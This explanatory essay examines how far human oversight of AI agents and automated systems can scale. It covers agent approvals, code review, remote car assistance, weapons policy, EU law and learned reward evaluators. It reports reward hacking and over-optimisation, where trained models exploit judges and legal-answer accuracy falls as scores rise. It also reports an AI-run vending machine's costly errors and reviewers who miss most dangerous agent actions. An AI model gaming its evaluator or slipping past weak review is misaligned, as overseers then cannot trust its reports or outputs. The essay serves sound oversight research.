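The longer an agent works, the harder it is for a person to watch it closely. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and the research on vigilance suggests that those who try will not do it well.

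The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it seeks approval for an action. Offering choices is about as close as a widely used product comes to the utility-querying agent, because the system does the planning and asks a person which result they would prefer. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

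The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about eight in every 1,000, appeared irreversible. At two minutes per action, a person could review those eight in 16 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take about 33 hours.

If the system can recognise irreversible actions, a small number of approvals could therefore cover most of them. Both percentages are a model's estimates, and the 73% is an upper limit because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

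### Code review when the code doubles

Reviewing code is an older and more demanding job than approving commands. A developer submits a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

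The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a written comment, fell from 39% to 21%.

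The shares don't fully show what changed because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table converts the shares into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the increase.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
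| Automated review, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person rose only slightly. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers' approvals without comments roughly doubled, and about nine times as many pull requests got no human review. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company dealt with the remaining pull requests by approving them quickly or leaving them to machines. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each.

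A silent approval can follow a careful reading, of course. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

The code did not get worse by the available measures. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely than usual to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. If human comments had been catching many serious errors that the automated reviewers missed, reversals should have become more common as those comments declined. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing it, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

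AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval, although they went through no more rounds of revision. The most likely reason is that they were waiting in a queue. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically, without human review. The company had adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending for them, so other companies may not feel the same pressure as quickly.

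People remain involved in writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people stay involved. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area of engineering.

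A person who steers a change because the agent would otherwise get stuck is making up for something the agent cannot do, so the 88% should not be read as a measure of oversight. The person may also notice a dangerous change, which is a valuable side effect. As agents improve, they will need this help less often, and the side effect will disappear with it unless companies pay for review separately.

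Reviewing work in larger units can help with the volume, until the units become too large to understand. An engineer at Google Cloud describes spending days with an AI agent on a pull request so large that no single reviewer could understand it all. Splitting it up did not work well because the first piece depended on the second, which depended on the third. A single command, however, is often too small to show its purpose. A plan of a page or two seems a better size, though none of these studies tested different sizes on the same work.

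### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals had the same problem long before AI agents existed. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the electronic record may show a warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue...* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians might have too much to take in at once, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert after seeing it for months.

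The records supported the first explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Repeats made up about a third of all reminders. But clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, so clinicians may have had good reasons to postpone some of them.

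If the same is true of AI agents, asking reviewers fewer questions about each task, and never repeating one, may help more than giving them fewer tasks. The "don't ask again" button in Claude Code is an attempt at this, but a remembered answer can cover far more than the original question did. A user who approves one Python program and then stops the prompts for Python lets later programs run without reviewing them.

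Later work shows why a high dismissal rate is hard to interpret. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that staff at one US hospital overrode 73% of the most common drug alerts. Experts judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. If both figures apply to the same alerts, about 29 in every 100 alerts were wrongly overridden. The 73% figure alone does not show how many overrides were appropriate, and Claude Code's 97% has the same limitation.

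### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis request human input much less often. The car's software drives and sends a question to a remote assistant when a situation is unclear, for example when a road may be closed. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the software keeps control of the steering and brakes.

In November 2023, the driverless car company Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that assistants were helping each car for 2% to 4% of its time on the road. With 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time, one assistant would be busy 60% of the time. The spare time is necessary because a car in traffic cannot wait long. If the cars needed help independently, two or more of the 20 would need it at once about 12% of the time. Sharing assistants reduces this problem, since ten assistants for 200 cars would have more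 requests than they could handle only about 4% of the time.

Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working forty-hour weeks, so the ratio of cars to employees is closer to ten to one. The ratio also depends on which jobs are counted. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car when all operations staff were included.

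These ratios show that a few people can support a large fleet of machines that make decisions every fraction of a second, as long as the machines rarely need help and don't all need it at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights, but that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people when all its machines meet the same unfamiliar problem at once.

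A driverless car is more dangerous when its software makes a confident mistake, because it does not request help from a remote assistant. In October 2023, another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which hit them too. Cruise told regulators that its software had mistaken this for a collision with the side of the car. The car normally pulled over after a minor collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath. More remote assistants would not have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving again without waiting for advice.

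## Competitive and legal pressures on keeping people in the loop

The software company whose pull requests tripled could have hired reviewers at the same rate, but its competitors might not have spent money on doing the same. People who expect burdensome review to be abandoned usually cite competition as the reason.

Two hypothetical travel companies, A and B, sell similar booking assistants. At both, an employee checks every booking before the assistant pays for it. The check takes an hour, and the cheapest fare is sometimes gone by then. The table gives each company's yearly profit in millions of euros, with A's profit first.

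| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| A drops review | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 million more by dropping review, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 7 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had kept it. Neither takes customers from the other, and travellers who receive the wrong tickets go back to booking for themselves.

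The result depends on how much the mistakes cost. If a company that dropped review alone earned only 9 million, because customers noticed the errors and left, each company would keep review as long as the other did. An agreement to keep review would then need no outside enforcement, whereas with the numbers in the table both companies would have a reason to break it.

### Arguments that autonomous systems win

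Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) gave an early version of the competitive argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. Companies automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, so machines make more and more of the decisions and people have fewer chances to intervene in time. They add that the machines become harder to replace as society comes to rely on them.

Most of their evidence is about labour, not oversight. In 2000, for example, the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, but a pilot on the ground can still decide when an unmanned aircraft fires. Their example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, is more relevant, because a trading program that waits eight seconds for approval has usually missed the price. After the crash, US regulators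 introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices moved too far, which apply to every trader at once so that nobody loses business by waiting.

A tool AI only provides information, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent than agents as well as less efficient, because agents can learn from acting. For example, a travel assistant that makes bookings finds out which airlines pay refunds promptly, while one that only recommends flights learns this only if the traveller mentions it. If Branwen is right, a company that insists on human approval for every action will fall further behind each year as its competitors use agents.

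This half of the argument seems weaker to me because an agent can learn by acting in simulated tasks and still wait for approval in real ones.

The speed advantage is harder to counter, and customers want it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because their users ask for them and it makes business sense.

Christiano's grant summary *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) accepts that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves. It is limiting because people can approve only what they understand. Christiano proposes the prediction scheme described earlier as an alternative to both constant approval and no oversight. The travel companies could do something similar by letting the assistant book immediately and having an employee check one booking in 100 afterwards. They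 would keep nearly all the speed and still discover common faults, although the check would come too late to help a traveller who got the wrong ticket. Competition therefore pushes companies much harder to stop waiting for people than to stop consulting them altogether.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that influence, and institutions that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't. This could happen without any AI seeking power. It would also weaken legislation, the usual remedy for a competitive race, because people would have less influence over lawmakers. The argument is plausible but hard to test, and the paper doesn't estimate how quickly people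 would lose influence. For now, governments can still impose rules that companies don't want.

### How the United States controls autonomous weapons

Armies are under more competitive pressure than travel companies, because a slow decision can get people killed. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

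The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. The United States told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation.

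The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. An autonomous weapon normally has to pass four stages:

1. Three senior officials approve it before formal development.
2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
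3. Three senior officials, two of them holding the same posts as before, approve it again before the forces receive it.
4. In use, it must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

Six signatures can therefore cover every shot that a type of weapon ever fires, unless its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. As with approving an agent's plan instead of each command, circumstances can change after the approval. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of tanks that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

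Speed is the reason for one of the directive's exemptions. Suppose a ship's radar detects 20 missiles 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The crew has 50 seconds, or 2.5 seconds per missile if the same person has to approve every interception. Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against such attacks do not need the six signatures, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. The operator is on the loop and has very little time to notice a mistake.

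In attacks, radio jamming can matter more than speed. If the enemy has cut the connection to a drone, no operator can approve its targets, however many the army employs. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can keep working without radio control and reportedly selects and attacks targets by itself. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths.

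However, armies that can remove the operator do not always do so. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorised fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, although the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

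Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that people should keep the final decision in ground combat. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. After radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that machines may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but thinks they cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. Because a person made the decision that day and the mistake still happened, the story is better evidence for another of Ramos's suggestions, that AI should point out contradictions to the person deciding.

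### Pressure for faster adoption in 2026

The competitive argument became part of US policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and orders US agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that.

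The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and defines control as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do both, so the definition does not require anyone to approve the system's actions in advance.

The memorandum also puts pressure on suppliers. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure no company can block the use of AI that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that insists on human approval could then lose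 its contract to one that does not, much as in the travel example.

Congress has pushed partly in the other direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control. It would create a register of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

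The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Giving each drone its own trained operator adds to the cost, so the command will have a financial reason to assign more drones to each operator, even if nobody intends to weaken human control.

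### When mistakes cost more than review

Review can also save money for a company that has to pay for the harm its systems do. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and each harmful action costs the company $10,000. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would save an average of $1.36 per action. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends eight seconds on each action, review costs about 13 cents per action, so even careless review would save about ten times what it costs.

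Human review is harder to justify financially if an automated check has already blocked most of the harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the check would have missed. At that rate, human review would save about 6 cents per action, less than it costs. It would pay for itself only if each harmful action cost the company more than about $23,000. These figures leave out delays and false alarms, which would make review look worse.

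In this calculation, the company considers its own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm. A wrong booking could cost a traveller a valuable contract while the company refunds only the ticket. Liability law can shift more of the loss to the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. But the airline had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, which gives a company little reason to have someone read every answer.

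An AI agent's mistakes can cost a company money even if nobody sues. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* how Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Better models and oversight tools had improved the results in an earlier trial at Anthropic's offices, but one of those tools was a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Losing money gives a company a reason to want better supervision, but not necessarily by a person.

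The loss of trust after a serious accident can do a company much more harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

Armies depend on trust too. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Allies might then stop US forces from using their bases or airspace. Gallego added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily introduced weapon. Losing an airbase would probably outweigh the benefit of making each decision a few seconds faster.

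### What European law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in education and the courts. It does not apply to purely military systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

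- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, a fine that size could outweigh the savings from dropping review.

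An overseer on the loop can be enough under Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Telling overseers about automation bias may not help them much in catching problems that the machine fails to report, as the experiments on decision aids showed. The Act requires more than awareness, but an overseer can start with all the abilities it lists and still be missing most problems a hundred days later.

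These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Even then, the duties will not cover many agents, because an agent that books travel or writes code is not necessarily high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems built to run largely without people.

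EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, and a person who approves everything costs the least. Regulators therefore say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

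### A British proposal for an international agreement

A European rule does not bind a competitor that sells only in other countries, and it does not cover weapons. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

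The proposal does not yet define control in practical terms. A country could claim to keep control of a drone because a person approved each target, supervised 50 drones at once, or approved the design three years earlier. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so British companies have no new duty in the meantime.

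Disclosure and independent checks may be the most useful parts. If countries are willing to keep human review as long as their rivals do, they mainly need to know what their rivals are doing. But if each country would gain by dropping review regardless of what the others did, they would also need penalties, which the announcement doesn't describe.

### Reviewers who make a bad system look acceptable

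Requiring a human reviewer may even do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that these policies rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people generally cannot provide. Officials often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

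Green's second criticism is that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. Adding a human reviewer lets the office say that an official makes every decision, instead of having to defend the software's error rate. It can say this even if the official spends 30 seconds on each case and agrees with the software 98% of the time.

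The reviewer may then take the blame for the system's mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent inattention among its drivers, a foreseeable problem when the job is to watch a machine that rarely fails.

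It may still make sense for the law to require oversight. Green proposes that a public body should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the body goes ahead. This would make the institution responsible for proving that its reviewers can do the job, instead of leaving the reviewers to answer for failures afterwards.

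Such evidence can cost less than the Swedish mammography trial, which followed more than 100,000 women. The welfare office could plant 200 known errors among its ordinary cases. If its reviewers caught 120 of them, the office could be 95% confident that they catch between about 53% and 67% of errors of that kind. The test would provide little evidence about other kinds of error, and reviewers might be more careful if they knew about it. Lawmakers would also have to decide what catch rate is good enough, which is difficult when a missed error can leave a family without income.

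Requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of dangerous actions would raise the question of whether they have to be human. Article 14 requires human oversight no matter how well a machine performs, so a company would still need human reviewers even if its automated check caught six times as many dangerous actions as they did.

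## Tests of machines that stand in for the human evaluator

Machines already make most of the judgements used in training AI systems. Learned evaluators, such as the automatic check in Claude Code, clearly reduce the number of human judgements a system needs. It is less clear that they stay accurate once another AI system starts learning what they reward.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Developers often ask people to compare two outputs instead of scoring one, because people's choices can stay consistent even when their scores vary. A traveller might rate the same hotel 80 on Monday and 65 on Friday, yet choose it over a worse hotel on both days. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method. Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward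 model scores highly.

The reward model gives each output a score *r* and predicts a person's choice from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the evening train a score of 2 and the early flight a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the traveller will prefer the train. Training then moves the two scores closer together if the traveller chooses the flight, and slightly further apart if the traveller chooses the train. After enough comparisons, the model can also score trips that nobody has compared, which saves human work.

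Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. A reward model trained this way can therefore predict which of two plans a person would prefer, but not whether either plan is acceptable. Deciding when a system should stop and consult a person requires other information.

### How much human time the early experiments used

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hours of human judgments could train a system that practised for far longer. Contractors watched two one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. They took three to five seconds per choice on average.

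| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Robot backflip | 900 | Consistent backflips, after less than an hour of human time |

Each experiment with contractors took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so cutting the number of questions much further would have saved little money.

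These judgements were easy because anyone can see in two seconds whether a robot is falling over. In the game Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level. A two-second clip would show few of the consequences that a travel assistant or a coding agent has to consider.

The timing of the answers also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on forever. The early clips had not included such play, so the reward model had never learned to penalize it. Asking questions throughout training worked much better.

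The same year, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a learned evaluator that blocks actions. A person watched a system learn an Atari game and stopped every move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as entering a forbidden part of the screen. After about four and a half hours, a model trained on those decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe in two simple games. In a third game with more varied dangers, it cut the death rate to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

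Saunders and colleagues also worked out how the human time grows:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples that the evaluator needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. But a system that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would attempt one in only about 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

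Learning from a safer system therefore takes more human time, because people spend nearly all of it watching safe behaviour. Developers can avoid much of this work by deliberately looking for dangerous cases or creating them. The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. An early version of the evaluator for the third game failed late in training, when the system began dying in a way that the evaluator did not detect. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data, and the retrained evaluator cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

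### From human answers to written standards

A company that trains a chatbot needs people to judge medical advice, legal answers and computer code, and each judgement takes much longer than three seconds. In 2022, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI that moved part of this work to a model. People wrote a list of principles, and the model used them to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices replaced human ones in training the chatbot to be harmless, while people continued to judge which answers were helpful.

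When a model stands in for the human evaluator, people write the standard and the model applies it to each case. This resembles the original problem of writing down in advance everything that matters. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is easier to write than a program because a language model can interpret it in situations its author never considered, but the model may misinterpret it.

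By 2026, developers were choosing how to evaluate answers according to whether a program could check them. In mathematics and coding, they often use no reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how a program instead compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against a set of tests. People don't have to judge individual answers, but they still have to supply the references and tests, and a mistake in one of these affects every answer checked against it. In one well-known set of coding problems, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong.

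For questions without a checkable answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for travel plans might give 5 points for arriving on time, 3 for staying within budget and 2 for a clear itinerary. A clear plan that gets the traveller there on time but costs too much would earn 7 points out of 10, or 0.7.

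Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call this a standard way to train models on such questions. They sampled 16 answers per question, so a single pass through 12,500 questions would produce 200,000 answers. A person who spent two minutes grading each answer would need more than three years of forty-hour weeks, which makes human grading impractical. People instead do work that can be reused for many answers. For example, physicians wrote the rubrics for the 1,000 medical questions that Yang and colleagues used in one of their tests.

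### When a system learns what its evaluator overrates

A reward model will overrate some outputs and underrate others. These errors may do little harm when a travel assistant picks the best-scoring of three hotels, but if it picks from 10,000, the winner is likely to be one that the model overrated. AI researchers call the resulting failure over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse.

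Quality falls when the evaluator makes its worst errors on the kinds of output that optimisation favours. Ordinary random errors do not explain the fall. If they are normally distributed and vary as much as the true quality of hotels does, about half of the top-scoring hotel's apparent advantage is real, and a longer search still finds better hotels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount also does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

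Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. They could not afford enough human answers, so a large reward model played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those to select or train a language model's answers, and tracked what the large model thought of the results. When the smaller model picked the best of *n* answers, the true gain closely followed

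$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. To take round numbers, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The gain is then greatest at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and equals 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises *d* to 3 but lowers the gain to 0.75. The extra search makes the result worse.

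More human answers help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, and that quality improved steadily above that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If this rule held exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%, and doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons.

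A model again supplied the labels in that study, and the researchers fixed the comparisons before they knew what the trained system would produce. Aouad and colleagues did not settle whether choosing comparisons during training would work better, as the Pong experiment suggests it might. They found that the pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels, so occasional careless answers from tired people may matter less than feared, as long as the mistakes are random.

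Rubrics have not removed the problem. In a medical training run by Yang and colleagues, scores from the judge used in training and from a stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

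*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the training judge's decisions as the model learned. Every 25 training steps, three leading models assessed whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With a weak judge in medicine, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but of much the same kinds.

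In these studies, the better estimate of quality also comes from a model, so they show that the evaluators disagree but not which one is right. Legal questions with known answers provide a more direct test. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's score from its training evaluator rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and sounded more like a lawyer's.

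An evaluator's error rate does not by itself predict this damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned mathematics from rewards that were reversed on 40% of the questions. It still scored 72% on a test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. In another experiment, researchers gave a checker one predictable error that the model could learn to trigger, and the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct instead of 85.6%. Models vary in how well they tolerate random errors, though, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

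This helps explain which human mistakes are most dangerous in training. Occasional misclicks mostly slow learning, but reviewers who regularly approve confident summaries without reading them teach the system to write confident summaries, as Mitchell and colleagues feared.

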